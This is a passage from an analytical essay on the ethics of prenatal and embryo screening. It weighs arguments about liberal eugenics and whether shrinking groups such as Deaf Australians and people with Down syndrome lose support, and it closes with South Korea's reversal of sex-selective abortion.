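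He also expects parents' choices, taken together, to favor the traits he wants in his neighbors, because he thinks parents generally want those traits for their children. But his definition of improvement does not depend on that. Helping deaf parents have a deaf child also counts as improvement if they want one, an implication raised by a reader's question below the essay.

*The question eugenics never actually answered* (2026), a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, grants that parents may want a healthy child and focuses on the companies and experts who decide which traits parents can choose from and what counts as a better result. Its example is Heliospect Genomics, which reportedly offered to rank wealthy couples' embryos by predicted IQ. The company used data from half a million volunteers in the publicly supported UK Biobank, but made its own decisions about how to weight the data.

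Friedman could answer that a market has many menus and nobody has to buy from them, whereas a state has one menu and can enforce it. This is a good answer to the worry about concentrated power, but a weaker one to the problem of customers who cannot tell whether a score works.

The essay also proposes testing a scheme by asking whether the people it selects against would have designed the same one. The British interviews about inherited conditions suggest that this question often has no single answer, since even people with the same condition disagreed about screening.

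### How free choices could still go wrong

In *Backdoor to Eugenics* (1990), the sociologist Troy Duster thought eugenics was unlikely to return as a government program and more likely to arrive through health services, as individuals accepted screening and treatment one at a time under social and economic pressure. Denmark partly fits this description, because births of children with Down syndrome fell steeply there after officials had stopped aiming to prevent such births.

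Defenders of liberal eugenics can reply that the eugenics governments openly imposed was much worse. More than 60,000 Americans were sterilized after the Supreme Court upheld forced sterilization in 1927, according to the Effective Altruism Forum essay. A couple who avoid having a child with a fatal disease do nothing comparable to anyone. Duster's argument is therefore a better reason to look for pressure on parents than to forbid the choice. The accounts of British mothers who felt pushed toward testing or termination are the kind of evidence that would support his argument.

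In *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), Jürgen Habermas worried about how genetic design would affect the child. A teenager can challenge her upbringing and eventually reject it, but she can't do the same with a genome her parents chose for their own reasons. Habermas feared that people designed this way would not see themselves as the sole authors of their lives or as the equals of those who designed them. He made an exception for preventing serious disease, because we can reasonably presume that the child would agree.

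Michael Sandel, himself a critic of enhancement, objected to Habermas's argument on the grounds that children whose parents leave their genes to chance do not choose those genes either. Embryo selection raises a further problem for Habermas because it changes nobody's genome. Sparrow (2011) explains in *A Not-So-New Eugenics*, following the philosopher Derek Parfit, that a different choice of embryo would have produced a different person. The selected child therefore cannot complain that she would otherwise have had a freer life.

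The remaining part of Habermas's worry is about the parents' expectations. The bioethicist James Tabery imagines parents telling a child, "We paid for you to be smart." The parents only have to believe the score for this to do harm, and a child who falls short of it may suffer as much if the score has no predictive value as if it is accurate.

In *The Case against Perfection* (2007), Sandel objects that parents who select traits are trying to master something they should accept as given. He thinks parenthood teaches people to be open to what they did not choose, and that selection would weaken this attitude. Selection would also make parents responsible for more. People used to see a mother whose child had Down syndrome as unlucky, but where tests are available they may hold her responsible for not preventing it. If that happens, each couple who screens makes it slightly harder for the next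 couple to decline. Klausner and colleagues' work is somewhat reassuring about polygenic screening, since the average couple gains too little from it to justify blaming anyone who declines.

The philosopher Frances Kamm replied that wanting control for the sake of something good is not a vice. She also argued that before a child exists, there is no particular person whom the parents are failing to accept, and that afterwards they can love the child they have, whatever they had hoped for. This seems right about many parents, but it answers Sandel's claim about character better than his claim about blame, which depends on how other people treat parents who decline screening.

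Sparrow objects to the combined effect of parents' choices. In a society that discriminates against gay people or women, parents who have no prejudice themselves may still choose a straight child or a boy to give the child an easier life. Each choice is sensible, but together they could leave a population more uniform than any of the parents wanted. Sparrow thinks Agar's distinction does not prevent this, because sex, skin color and sexual orientation are not obviously life plans or capacities. The state could step in to prevent uniformity, but it would then be deciding which kinds of people there should be, which liberal eugenics was meant to avoid.

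In a 2011 article, Sparrow uses a different argument to reach a similar conclusion. He argues that if parents have a duty to produce the child with the best prospects, as the philosophers John Harris and Julian Savulescu claim, then in any given environment nearly all parents have a duty to choose the same genome. This is a reason to doubt that parents have such a duty, but it doesn't show that parents without it would converge on the same genome.

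The biological limits of current embryo screening are a fairly strong objection to Sparrow's argument, which assumes that parents will gain considerable control over their children's traits. Couples who screen embryos can only choose among their own, and even if they all selected for the same trait, their children would still differ. Suppose every couple in a country took the highest-scoring of four embryos for some trait, using a score that explained 10 percent of its variation. The average would rise, but under the model described above the overall variation would shrink by only about 2.5 percent in that generation, because the couples could not select for nearly all of the differences between people. The objection does not apply to traits that a test can identify outright, such as sex, and it would weaken if gene editing became safe and precise.

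### Can an outcome be eugenic if nobody aimed at it?

Catalina Devandas-Aguilar, then the United Nations special rapporteur on the rights of persons with disabilities, made the best-known claim about such combined effects in *Rights of persons with disabilities* (2019), a report to the Human Rights Council. Even without coercive state programs, she wrote, "the aggregate effect of many individual choices are likely to produce eugenic outcomes". Her claim was about choices made in societies where prejudice against people with disabilities is widespread. She also mentioned market pressure to have the best possible child.

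The claim holds up well as a prediction for Down syndrome, since births of babies with the condition in Europe have fallen far below the expected number. How much prejudice contributed is less clear. Devandas-Aguilar does not measure it, though the low uptake of screening in the Netherlands suggests that attitudes may matter.

For polygenic screening, the prediction is still far from true. If 1 percent of all births followed screening for type 1 diabetes, and each screened child's risk fell by ASRM's 0.12 percentage points, a million births would include about 3,388 future cases instead of 3,400. Actual uptake is much lower than 1 percent. So far, only screening for conditions like Down syndrome has high enough uptake and accuracy to noticeably change the total number of cases.

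Whether the outcome is eugenic depends partly on how the word is defined. Friedman defines eugenics broadly as the use of selective breeding to improve the human race. This definition requires someone to use selective breeding for that purpose, so a combined outcome that nobody aimed at cannot be eugenic.

One could instead apply the word "eugenic" to outcomes. An outcome would then be eugenic if selection against a trait that eugenicists wanted to eliminate leaves fewer people with it. The definition requires selection because births of children with Down syndrome would also fall steeply if European women went back to having their children at 20, and nobody would call that change eugenic. Under this definition, uncoordinated selection can have a eugenic outcome without anyone having a eugenic aim, as with births of children with Down syndrome in Denmark and Spain.

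But on this definition, calling an outcome eugenic does not show that it is unjust. Forced sterilization was wrong because of what officials did to people, and it would have been just as wrong if it had left the makeup of the population unchanged. When nobody forces anyone, a critic has to locate the injustice in the circumstances in which people chose or in how society treats those born with the trait. The moral claim in Devandas-Aguilar's sentence therefore depends mostly on the condition she attaches to it.

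### Who would be responsible?

The Federation for Women and Family Planning, which shares many of her aims, objected to her wording. In the Sexual Rights Initiative's *HRC 43 Statement on Item 3* (2020), it welcomed her criticism of prejudice but complained that talk of cumulative individual decisions shifts scrutiny from governments to women who have abortions.

Her recommendations don't do this. Devandas-Aguilar writes that the decision to test belongs to the pregnant woman alone, and she distances herself from groups that oppose abortion. She places the duties on states, which should make sure that prospective parents receive accurate information about life with a condition. States should also never treat screening as a cheaper alternative to services, as Denmark's 1977 committee did when it justified its program. Still, the risk raised by the objection is real, because readers who are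 told only about choices can be led to blame the people who choose and forget who designed and paid for the tests.

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young developed a way to discuss responsibility in such cases without looking for a culprit. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she describes Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her apartment and can't find another she can afford within reach of her job. The landlords and agents she deals with treat her decently and follow the rules, but she still faces homelessness because of the combined effect of many people's actions in the housing market. Young calls this structural injustice, which exists when social processes put a large group of people under a systematic threat of domination or deprivation while benefiting others.

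Young argues that the usual model of liability, which identifies who caused a harm and blames them, does not work here, and that everyone whose actions contribute to the process shares a responsibility to change it. This responsibility is forward-looking and does not imply guilt, and people can meet it only by acting together. How much each person has to do depends on how much power they have over the process, how much they benefit from it, how strong their interest in changing it is, and how readily they can organize.

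On this view, couples bear only a small share of the responsibility for the effects of prenatal and embryo screening. A couple has almost no power over the total, and could help more by supporting better schools and services for people with disabilities than by deciding differently about a pregnancy. That answers much of the federation's complaint. Health ministries and testing companies have far more power because they decide what to offer and how to describe it, and the companies also profit.

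In her foreword to Young's book, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum objected that a purely forward-looking responsibility lets people off too lightly. She argued that someone who has a duty to help change an unjust process, but does nothing for years, eventually deserves blame. Her point applies most strongly to bodies that can see the total, such as a ministry that publishes the number of terminations every year and so cannot plausibly claim ignorance. A couple may never have seen that number.

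On Young's account, critics of screening also cannot call a fall in births a structural injustice in itself, because it does not threaten any living person with domination or deprivation. The fall would contribute to one if people with the condition lost services or rights as their numbers declined. Her account applies more easily to the circumstances families face before anyone takes a test. Families with disabled children already live under a structural injustice if the parents can't find a suitable school or keep their jobs, and know that nobody will look after the child when they die. A couple who end a pregnancy because they foresee such a life are responding to that injustice, which a government could remove without restricting tests.

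## Whether a shrinking group loses support: Deaf Australians and people with Down syndrome

Some disability advocates fear that when fewer children are born with a condition, people who already have it will lose services, research and public sympathy. Philosophers call this the loss-of-support argument. In 1995 the sociologist Tom Shakespeare made a version of this argument, predicting that as a condition became rarer, less effort would go into finding a treatment, and the people who still had it would be more isolated, face more prejudice and find it harder to press for an accessible society.

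If the argument is right, a group's decline could feed on itself:

1. Fewer people join the group.
2. Services for the group become harder to fund and staff, and some close.
3. Life gets harder for the remaining members.
4. People who could join, or who could have a child who would belong, have more reason to avoid it.

The fourth step leads back to the first, but such a loop need not eliminate the group. Suppose that losing 100 members leads, through the other steps, to losing 20 more. Those 20 losses lead to another four, and so on, for a total of 125. The loop makes the decline a quarter larger and then stops. It continues until nobody is left only if every 100 losses cause at least 100 more.

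### Fewer patients, more blood

Buchanan (1996), in *Choosing Who Will Be Disabled*, replied that the argument was a sweeping generalization with very little evidence. He cited a counterexample from the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who had found that support for people with thalassaemia in Greece improved as their numbers fell. Buchanan also objected that the argument considers only the interests of people who will have disabilities and ignores those of prospective parents. He thought it proved too much, because it would count against preventing any disability by any means, including the blindness that gonorrhea can cause in newborns. *From Chance to Choice* (2000), a book on genetics and justice by Buchanan, Dan Brock, Norman Daniels and Daniel Wikler, makes much the same case.

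Only the first of these replies is about whether support falls. The other two show that a loss of support would not settle what parents or doctors should do. In 2006 the legal scholar Colin Gavaghan sensibly concluded from this that governments could respond to fears of lost support by guaranteeing that support, which would be better than requiring reluctant parents to add to the group's numbers.

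Something similar happened in Cyprus, where one person in seven carries a gene for beta-thalassaemia. In the early 1980s, the Greek Orthodox Church began requiring couples to show a certificate of testing before it would marry them. Medicover Genetics' *Genetic testing of thalassemia* reports that births of affected children fell significantly and that treatment improved for existing patients, because without that fall the island would have run short of blood. Medicover sells genetic tests, so this is weak evidence, but the mechanism is plausible. Care can still remain poor after numbers fall. *Access to health care for patients with thalassaemia in Greece* found that patients still face barriers to care, especially if they have low incomes or live far from a transfusion center.

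Whether a smaller group is better or worse off depends a good deal on the kind of support. If patients share a limited supply, such as donated blood, halving their number doubles what is available for each. But if a service has high fixed costs, the cost per patient rises as the group shrinks. For example, if a clinic costs $1 million a year to keep open, plus $5,000 for each patient, it costs $10,000 per patient with 200 patients and $15,000 with 100. A health service looking for savings then has more reason to close it.

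A language depends even more directly on the size of the group, because the support comes from the other people who use it. Halving a group of 100 signers cuts the number of possible conversation pairs from 4,950 to 1,225. If the loss-of-support argument holds for any group, it should hold for one that shares a language few other people know.

*From Chance to Choice* also contains an argument that could connect a group's size to its standing. The book compares society to a card game among people aged five to 50. If they play contract bridge, the five-year-olds cannot take part, and if they play a simpler game, the adults enjoy it less. Buchanan and his co-authors call the adults' stake in the harder game the "maximizing interest" and consider it morally legitimate. They argue that people without disabilities likewise have a legitimate interest in how demanding society's institutions are.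 If a society settled such conflicts by adding up interests, every fall in the number of people with a disability would weaken their claim to be included.

Disability rights advocates found the comparison with children insulting and thought it misrepresented how accommodation works. Ramps at street corners help people pushing strollers, and captions help people learning a language, so including more people often gives everyone more options. This wider use is also a reason to expect some kinds of support to survive when a group shrinks, but it applies less to a Deaf club, which few people outside the Deaf community would miss.

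### Johnston's forecast for Auslan

Auslan is the sign language of Australia's Deaf community. Writers often use "Deaf" for people who belong to a signing community and "deaf" for people who cannot hear well. *Deafness is not disability* (2007) quotes the linguist Trevor Johnston as saying that not all deaf people sign, not all signers are deaf, and some signers do not identify with the Deaf community.

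Johnston (2004), in *W(h)ither the deaf community?*, used school enrollments, census data and newborn hearing tests to argue that severe childhood deafness had long been less common in Australia than people assumed. He estimated that about 6,500 deaf Australians signed, while Merv Hyde and Des Power had estimated about 15,400 in 1991. *Going, going, but not gone*, a later study, summarizes his forecast that the community, which had been shrinking for decades, would shrink faster and could be extinct within half a lifetime.

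Johnston gave several causes. Better medical care prevents some childhood deafness, and genetic science might prevent more. A child with a cochlear implant, a device that stimulates the hearing nerve directly, is still deaf without it but can often learn spoken language much more easily. Mainstreaming, which means teaching deaf children in ordinary schools, separates them from one another without changing their hearing.

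That separation matters because few members of the Deaf community are born into it. Most deaf people have hearing families and learn to sign at school, from the children of Deaf families, or as adults. The number of new deaf signers is roughly the number of deaf children multiplied by the share who learn to sign. If both fell by 30 percent, there would be 51 percent fewer new signers, although neither change looks catastrophic by itself.

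Hearing parents make most of these choices. They want their child to hear and to attend the local school, and they may have no view about Auslan's future. The people who lose if the language declines are mainly Deaf adults, and deaf children who would have benefited from it. Prenatal screening has a similar division between those who choose and those who lose, but the parents of deaf children are choosing for a child they already have.

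Johnston expected immediate consequences for schooling in sign language and for programs that train teachers of deaf children. These consequences could easily reduce the number of signers further, because when a school has too few signing pupils to justify a signing teacher, the parents of the next deaf child have less reason to choose Auslan. Impact Ethics' *About Us, Without Us* (2015), an essay from within the Deaf community, explains what such a child could lose. A child with partial access to speech must constantly work out what they have missed. A signed language can offer full access, but only if a thriving community uses it.

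The loop can also start with the loss of support. Mainstreaming reduced the number of signers by taking deaf children out of the places where they had learned to sign. So if Deaf schools and the signing community shrink together, we cannot assume that the smaller community caused the closures.

### The replies, and what happened next

Johnston's critics accepted his main premise. Hyde, Power and Lloyd (2006), in *Comments on "W(h)ither the Deaf Community?"*, agreed that fewer children were being born deaf in Australia, that the decline would probably continue, and that other countries seemed to show the same pattern. They doubted that the decline would be as rapid as Johnston feared, or that it would affect Deaf people's lives and a lively community of signers as he predicted.

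The census counted about 5,300 people who used Auslan at home in 2001 and more than 16,000 in 2021, a figure that Deaf Australia's *Deaf Auslan Community* describes as too low. This increase doesn't settle whether the critics are right, because the count includes hearing people, such as relatives, interpreters and teachers. The number of deaf signers could have risen, fallen or stayed the same. If it had stayed at Johnston's 6,500, about 9,500 of the 16,000 would be hearing.

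The number of deaf children who learn Auslan would be a better early sign, because adults who already sign will go on being counted for decades. In Britain, the Deaf Ex-Mainstreamers Group found in an audit of deaf education that fewer deaf children were learning British Sign Language. Jones (2019), in *Where will Deaf is me be*, says the group has worried about this since 2005 and has compared sign languages with endangered spoken languages to see how people might revive them. The British trend fits Johnston's account, but it was reported by a campaigning group and can't replace Australian figures. Johnston's deadline of half a lifetime from 2004 is also still far off, at about 2044.

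There is better evidence that the community has lost some of its shared places. The Deaf Australians in *Going, going, but not gone* were resilient and had a strong common history, but they were uneasy about the future. According to the summary in Emmanuel Centre's *Auslan, Technology and Deaf Clubs in Context*, they described feeling loss and disconnection as the Deaf clubs that had given them a sense of home and control disappeared. Clubs have fixed costs, so a shrinking membership threatens them, but members can also drift away because they have other ways to keep in touch.

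Government support for Auslan grew while some of the Deaf community's own institutions were closing. Australia added Auslan to its national school curriculum in 2016, and the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which the government began introducing in 2013, pays for interpreters for many Deaf people. But a government can pay for interpreters much more easily than it can give a child many other signers to play with.

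### People with Down syndrome gained support as births fell

Prenatal diagnosis of Down syndrome began around 1970, when many children with the condition did not go to school. Until 1971, English authorities could classify children with severe learning disabilities as unsuitable for education, and local health departments ran training centers for them instead. In the United States, a 1975 law guaranteed every child with a disability a free public education. Schooling therefore became much more accessible in both countries during the first years of prenatal testing.

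Medical care needed more improvement. In 1982 a newborn with Down syndrome in Bloomington, Indiana, died after his parents refused an operation on his blocked esophagus and the state's courts let the refusal stand. Congress responded in 1984 by requiring states that took federal child-protection grants to treat withholding such care as medical neglect. People with Down syndrome now live several decades longer than they did in the mid-twentieth century, in large part because of better access to treatment, including heart surgery.

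Research is a more mixed case. Asch (2003), in *Disability Equality and Prenatal Testing*, complained that Congress had agreed to fund the Human Genome Project, at a planned cost of $3 billion, on the promise of treatments and cures. For most genetic conditions, she wrote, researchers had instead produced prenatal tests, which do nothing for anyone living with the condition. That could be a loss of support without any fall in numbers, though detecting a gene is also much easier than treating its effects. Congress later asked for more research on Down syndrome, and in 2018, seven years after American doctors began offering NIPT, the National Institutes of Health started INCLUDE, a program to study the health of people who have the condition.

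Legal standing improved too. The United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, commits governments to recognize people with disabilities as equal before the law, include them in general education and protect their right to vote. Spain, where terminations have reduced births of children with Down syndrome by 83 percent, changed its electoral law in 2018 to give the vote to about 100,000 people with disabilities whom courts had excluded. In 2023 Mar Galcerán, who has Down syndrome, took a seat in Valencia's regional parliament.

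Britain's Down Syndrome Act followed in 2022. It requires the government to publish guidance on meeting the needs of people with Down syndrome in England, and health, education, social care and housing authorities to have due regard to that guidance. The Act provides no money and creates no new service, so it improves the group's standing more clearly than its support. Still, Parliament passed a law for people with this one condition at a time when most women who received a prenatal diagnosis of it ended the pregnancy, which is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the argument that a shrinking group loses support.

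### How real was the progress?

The bioethicist Bonnie Steinbock wrote that in the United States, too, attitudes toward disability had become more progressive as prenatal screening spread, and gave the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 as evidence. Asch replied that the progress was illusory, or at least grossly exaggerated. A decade after the Act, people with disabilities were still less educated, less likely to be employed and less involved in politics than other Americans, and they frequently lost discrimination cases in court. In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled that state employees could not sue their employers for damages under the Act's employment provisions. In 2002 it upheld a rule that let companies reject a worker if the job would endanger that worker's own health.

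Asch makes a good case that legal rights had not brought equality. But the loss-of-support argument requires evidence of a decline, and a group can be badly off while its position improves. Her evidence also concerns disability in general, including a census survey that found some level of disability in 19.7 percent of Americans. People with Down syndrome make up only about one in 300 of a group that size. Most disabilities come from illness, injury or age, so prenatal screening hardly changes the number of people who benefit from general disability law, but it can reduce the number who benefit from specialist clinics and research on Down syndrome.

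Support may also depend on which families have children with the condition. *Between us we cover the world* warns that uneven access to screening could make Down syndrome very rare in some communities and relatively common in others. Families with money and political influence could then stop meeting anyone who has it. In Scotland, however, live births with the condition were almost equally common in rich and poor areas. Screening could still produce an imbalance there if the gap in terminations between them kept growing.

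The last step of the loop, in which worse support discourages parents, looks weak in Denmark. Most women there already accept screening, and nearly all end the pregnancy after a diagnosis, so worse services could not raise either rate much. The effect could be larger in the Netherlands, where far fewer women are screened.

Couples also can't respond to support they don't know about. Asch describes a study in which Abby Lippman and Benjamin Wilfond found that counselors told parents of young children with Down syndrome about school, play and relationships, but told prospective parents mostly about medical complications. If that is still common, improvements or declines in services may do little to change decisions about pregnancies.

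### The test that has not been done

No published study appears to have tested whether support for people with Down syndrome falls where births fall. A comparison between countries like Malta and Spain would be hard to interpret because countries also differ in wealth and in what they spend on everyone else. Denmark offers a better test because the number of children born there with Down syndrome fell in 2005 to about half its level in the years just before. The children born in 2005 started school around 2011. A researcher could compare the teaching and therapy received by pupils with Down syndrome born before and after the drop, using pupils with other intellectual disabilities to allow for general changes in school spending.

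Until someone does this, the good record of the past 50 years is weaker evidence against the argument than it looks. Births fell, but people with Down syndrome lived longer, so their total number kept growing in countries such as the United States and Canada. Parents' associations there did not face a shrinking membership. Much of the progress also came from a wider disability rights movement and growing wealth, and it might have been greater without screening.

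Numbers, support and standing have not moved together so far. For people with Down syndrome, support and legal standing rose while births fell below the expected number. For Deaf Australians, government support grew while clubs closed, and the census does not show how many deaf signers remain. An argument from screening to gradual disempowerment would need to show that a loss of numbers leads to a loss of standing, and neither history shows this. The Deaf case gives more reason to worry about support that only members can give each other, because a government can keep funding interpreters after the community that made the language worth learning has dispersed.

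## South Korea: selection against girls that reversed

South Koreans had 116.5 boys for every 100 girls in 1990 and 105.1 in 2023, close to the natural ratio of about 105, according to The Korea Times' *Koreans’ preference for sons plummets as more say they want daughters* (2025). The excess of boys came from sex-selective abortion, the ending of a pregnancy because of the sex of the fetus. Korea is most useful for answering the last of the five questions asked of every case, whether the trend can reverse.

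| Year | Boys per 100 girls, all births | Boys per 100 girls, third and later children |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 116.5 | 193.7 |
| 2000 | 110.1 | 143.6 |
| 2010 | 106.9 | 110.9 |
| 2020 | 104.9 | 106.7 |

The sex ratio among third and later children peaked in 1993 at 209.7 boys per 100 girls, while the ratio among first children mostly stayed normal. Most of these figures come from Song (2021), *'Preference for Sons' is a Thing of the Past*, and the 1990 figure for later children comes from Sungho Cho (2024), *Sex-Ratio-at-Birth Imbalances and the Sex Ratio at Marriage in Korea*.

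### Small families, ultrasound and the wish for a son

Korean families had preferred sons for centuries, because property passed through the male line and sons supported their parents in old age. When families were large, this preference hardly affected the sex ratio at birth. Korean women averaged about six children in the early 1960s, and a couple with six children has only about a 1.4 percent chance of having no son, compared with 24 percent for a couple with two. Having more children until a boy was born did not change the national ratio, because each new baby still had the usual chance of being a girl.

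Ultrasound scans that could reveal a fetus's sex spread in the 1980s, just as the average number of children fell to about two. The demographer Christophe Guilmoto argues that couples select by sex only if they want a son, can get a test and an abortion, and feel pressure to keep the family small. Japan also traditionally favored sons, but *Old Habits Die Hard* (Yoo, Hayford and Agadjanian, 2016) points out that families there had shrunk before the technology arrived, and that the sex ratio never became skewed.

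The Korean government contributed to this by campaigning for two-child families. Because it wanted fewer births, it also rarely enforced the law against abortion. It did not want fewer girls, and in one slogan it told couples to stop at two, "daughter or son".

Kashyap and Villavicencio (2016), in *The Dynamics of Son Preference, Technology Diffusion, and Fertility Decline*, simulated a population of a million to see how these conditions interact. Each woman in the simulation either wants at least one son or does not, and access to ultrasound grows over time. If she wants a son, has only daughters and can learn the sex of the fetus, her readiness to abort a girl depends on how large other families are:

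probability = 1.7 × children she already has ÷ average number of children per woman

In the model, a woman with one daughter would abort a girl 57 percent of the time if women averaged three children. She would do so every time if they averaged 1.6, as they did in 1990, because the probability is capped at 1. First pregnancies follow a separate rule with a much lower probability. Kashyap and Villavicencio chose 1.7 because it made the simulated sex ratio match the real one, so the formula does not measure what women did.

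The share of Korean women who said they must have a son fell from 48 percent in 1985 to 26 percent in 1994, yet the ratio of boys to girls rose. The simulation helps explain why. The women who still insisted on a son had smaller families and better access to ultrasound. If the share had stayed at its 1980 level of about 50 percent, the simulated ratio would have leveled off at around 120 boys per 100 girls.

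No couple had a reason to consider the national sex ratio, since one abortion in 1990 changed it by about 0.0004 of a point. Some of the sons would struggle to find wives, but that was decades away, and whether a particular son married would depend on what thousands of other couples did. Even if a couple foresaw the shortage of women, they would gain nothing by having a girl if they wanted a boy to continue the family line.

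### The girls missing from 1990

Hyunkuk Cho (2025), in *The Estimation of the Number of Aborted Girls in South Korea*, uses the number of boys born each year to estimate how many girls there should have been, taking 106 boys per 100 girls as normal. For 1990 the calculation is:

- Boys born: 349,617
- Girls expected: 349,617 × 100/106 = 329,827
- Girls born: 300,121
- Girls missing: 329,827 − 300,121 = 29,706

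About one expected girl in 11 was therefore missing, or one for every 22 babies born, so a fairly small share of couples could produce a very lopsided sex ratio. The estimate of missing girls rises to about 32,800 if the normal ratio is taken as 105 and falls to about 26,600 if it is taken as 107. Some couples probably aborted boys too, in which case the number of aborted girls is higher.

The year 1990 was also the Year of the White Horse in the Chinese zodiac, which many Koreans considered a bad year to have a girl. The years on either side averaged about 18,200 missing girls, so the zodiac may account for some 11,500 of the 1990 total. But 1993 and 1994 each had more than 29,000 missing girls, and neither was a Horse year. From 1981 to 2010, about 340,000 girls were missing, equal to 3.8 percent of the girls who were born.

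### Did the ban on telling parents work?

In 1987 the government banned doctors from revealing the sex of a fetus, an offense punishable by up to three years in prison or a fine of up to $10,000. It suspended the licenses of eight doctors in 1990 and began enforcing the ban more strictly in 1994 (Das Gupta 2017, *Is banning sex-selection the best approach for reducing prenatal discrimination*).

The ratio rose after the ban came in, from 108.8 in 1987 to 116.5 in 1990, and was still 115.2 in 1994. It then fell to 108.2 by 1997, so the ban alone probably did little, while the tougher enforcement may have helped. But the government also began a media campaign in the mid-1990s warning of a shortage of girls, and the desire for sons was already weakening. Das Gupta found no rigorous study that isolates the effect of the ban. As late as 2002, there were 141 boys for every 100 girls among third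 and later children, so determined couples could evidently still find a doctor who would tell them the sex of the fetus.

Das Gupta also notes that the ratio did not rise after the Constitutional Court ruled against the ban in 2008. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because doctors still could not legally tell parents the sex of the fetus early enough for the information to lead to an abortion. In the Constitutional Court of Korea's *Case on the Prohibition of Revealing the Sex of a Fetus* (2008), the judges accepted the law's purpose but objected that it covered late pregnancy, when they considered abortion impossible. Parliament responded by allowing disclosure only after 32 weeks.

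On February 28, 2024, the court struck down the 32-week rule by six votes to three. Asia Economy's *Constitutional Court Rules Medical Law Unconstitutional for Prohibiting Fetal Gender Disclosure* reports that the majority thought the rule was unsuitable for protecting fetal life and restricted parents' access to information too much. The petitioners had argued that son preference had disappeared. The three dissenters wanted to keep the rule until parliament could set an earlier cutoff. That December, the National Assembly deleted the provision by 280 votes to none, with six abstentions, according to Asia Economy's *Pink?* The 2023 ratio of 105.1 predates both the ruling and the deletion, so it cannot show whether early disclosure now affects the ratio.

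China tried much harder to enforce a ban, with poor results. From 2006, local officials across the country monitored women pregnant with a second child, because couples whose first child was a girl were the most likely to select for a boy. Das Gupta reports that the ratio among second births then fell sharply, but only to 130, while the ratio among first births rose. Couples were apparently selecting for a boy in the first pregnancy, before they would be monitored. The overall ratio stayed near 120.

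### Why Koreans stopped insisting on sons

Smaller families and better technology cannot explain the reversal, because both should have made selection more common. The average number of children per woman was 0.80 in 2025 (The Korea Times, *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025*, 2026), half the 1990 level. If Koreans still wanted sons as much as in the 1980s, the ratio would almost certainly be far above normal, unless the ban was much more effective than the 2002 figures suggest.

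Attitudes changed greatly. The share of women who said they must have a son had fallen to 5.7 percent by 2015. In Gallup polling, 58 percent of Koreans preferred sons and 10 percent preferred daughters in 1992, but by 2024 only 15 percent preferred sons and 28 percent preferred daughters. Individuals changed their minds, too. Among Koreans in their twenties in 1992, 42 percent preferred sons, but when many of them were in their fifties, only 14 percent of that age group did.

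Yoo and colleagues analyzed surveys of about 40,000 married women from 1991 to 2012 and found that changes in individual characteristics, including both spouses' education and employment, did not explain the decline in son preference. Women's education was a more plausible explanation than their paid work, since their college enrollment rate rose from 22.5 percent in 1980 to 65.4 percent in 2000, while the share of women in the labor force stayed at around 50 percent for two decades.

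Chung and Das Gupta (2007), in *The Decline of Son Preference in South Korea*, reached a similar conclusion by comparing surveys from 1991 and 2003. They attributed 27 percent of the decline in son preference to more people being educated or living in cities, and 73 percent to changing norms. Even among people with similar education living in similar places, fewer insisted on a son in the later survey. But the share attributed to norms would also include most of the effects of pensions, new laws and media campaigns, because these reached nearly everyone at once.

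Chung and Das Gupta attribute much of the change in norms to industrialization and city life. In villages, sons inherited the land and nearby relatives enforced custom, but in a city a daughter could live near her parents and help them as easily as a son could. Das Gupta (2021) adds in *Son preference and “missing girls” in Asia* that national health insurance and pensions, introduced from 1977 onward, made parents less dependent on their sons' money. As people lived longer, they came to care more about affection and physical help, and many thought daughters were better at providing both.

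This explains why many parents now prefer girls, which the loss of old customs alone would not explain. Asia News Network's *‘Every parent needs a daughter’* cites a survey in which 62 percent of Koreans agreed that every family should have at least one daughter and 36 percent said the same about sons.

Family law reforms probably reinforced the change more than they started it. A 1989 reform gave daughters equal inheritance rights, but parliament abolished the system of male family heads only in 2005, when the ratio was already close to normal. Chung and Das Gupta argue that economic development was undermining son preference even while public policy still upheld the patriarchal family.

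A normal sex ratio at birth does not prove that selection has ended. Edlund and Lee (2013), in *Son Preference, Sex Selection and Economic Development*, found that over 60 years the link between parents' status and having sons changed from negative to positive. They argue that this fits a model in which parents still prefer and select sons, but ultrasound and economic development change which parents do so. Yoo and colleagues found that in 2012 a couple's plans for another child still depended on the sex of the children they had. Some selection may well have continued into the 2010s. But among third and later children, where selection had been most common, the ratio was 103.2 boys per 100 girls in 2019, which suggests that little selection remained by then.

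### The shortage of brides came too late

Selection against girls might correct itself, because women become more sought after as they become scarcer. Korea does have a shortage of brides. Sungho Cho estimates that in 2021 it had 19.6 percent more unmarried men than unmarried women, after allowing for the ages at which people marry. The excess was only 2.5 percent in Seoul but about 35 percent in North Gyeongsang province.

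But boys born in 1990 turned 33, about the average age at which Korean men first marry, only in 2023, 16 years after the sex ratio at birth had returned to the normal range. Men who had trouble finding wives in the mid-1990s, when the ratio began to fall, were born before couples could use ultrasound to select by sex.

For some of these men, falling births contributed more to the shortage than sex selection did. Korean men tend to marry women about three years younger, and births were falling steeply in the early 1980s. There were 138 boys born in 1981 for every 100 girls born in 1984, and there would still have been 136 if no girls had been missing in 1984. Selection matters more for boys born in 1990 and girls born in 1993, where it raised the number of boys per 100 girls from 97 to 105.

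If a scarcity of women helped to correct the trend, it must have done so as a forecast, because most Koreans had not yet experienced the shortage when the government warned them about it. That correction depended on officials who tracked the national sex ratio and publicized it. Without them, Koreans would have learned of the shortage about a generation later, when men had trouble finding wives.

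### Fewer girls, more rights

Korean women gained rights and standing during the years when selection against girls was at its worst and the number of girls born was well below normal. The country passed an employment equality law in 1987 and the inheritance reform in 1989, and it introduced quotas for women in politics in 2000.

Families can also treat their daughters worse as the number of girls rises, or better as it falls. Das Gupta cites research from Taiwan in which the spread of prenatal selection went along with fewer excess deaths among young girls and better schooling for them, presumably because more of the girls who were born were wanted. *Unwanted daughters* (Sharma and Rastogi, 2020) examines a ban on sex-selective abortion that reached different Indian states at different times. More girls were born as a result, but the ban did not change what parents wanted. Some girls received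 less support, and the gap in education between girls and boys widened.

### China, India and the limits of the Korean example

Korea's recovery was unusually fast and complete. In China the ratio fell from 117.8 in 2006 to 109.8 in 2024, about where Korea's was in 2000, according to The Economist's *The stunning decline of the preference for having boys* (2025). India's fell from 109.6 in 2010 to 106.8. Chung and Das Gupta predicted in 2007 that both countries might improve before they became as developed as Korea, and so far they seem to have been right. But China has had skewed births for about four decades, so such a trend won't necessarily correct itself within a generation.

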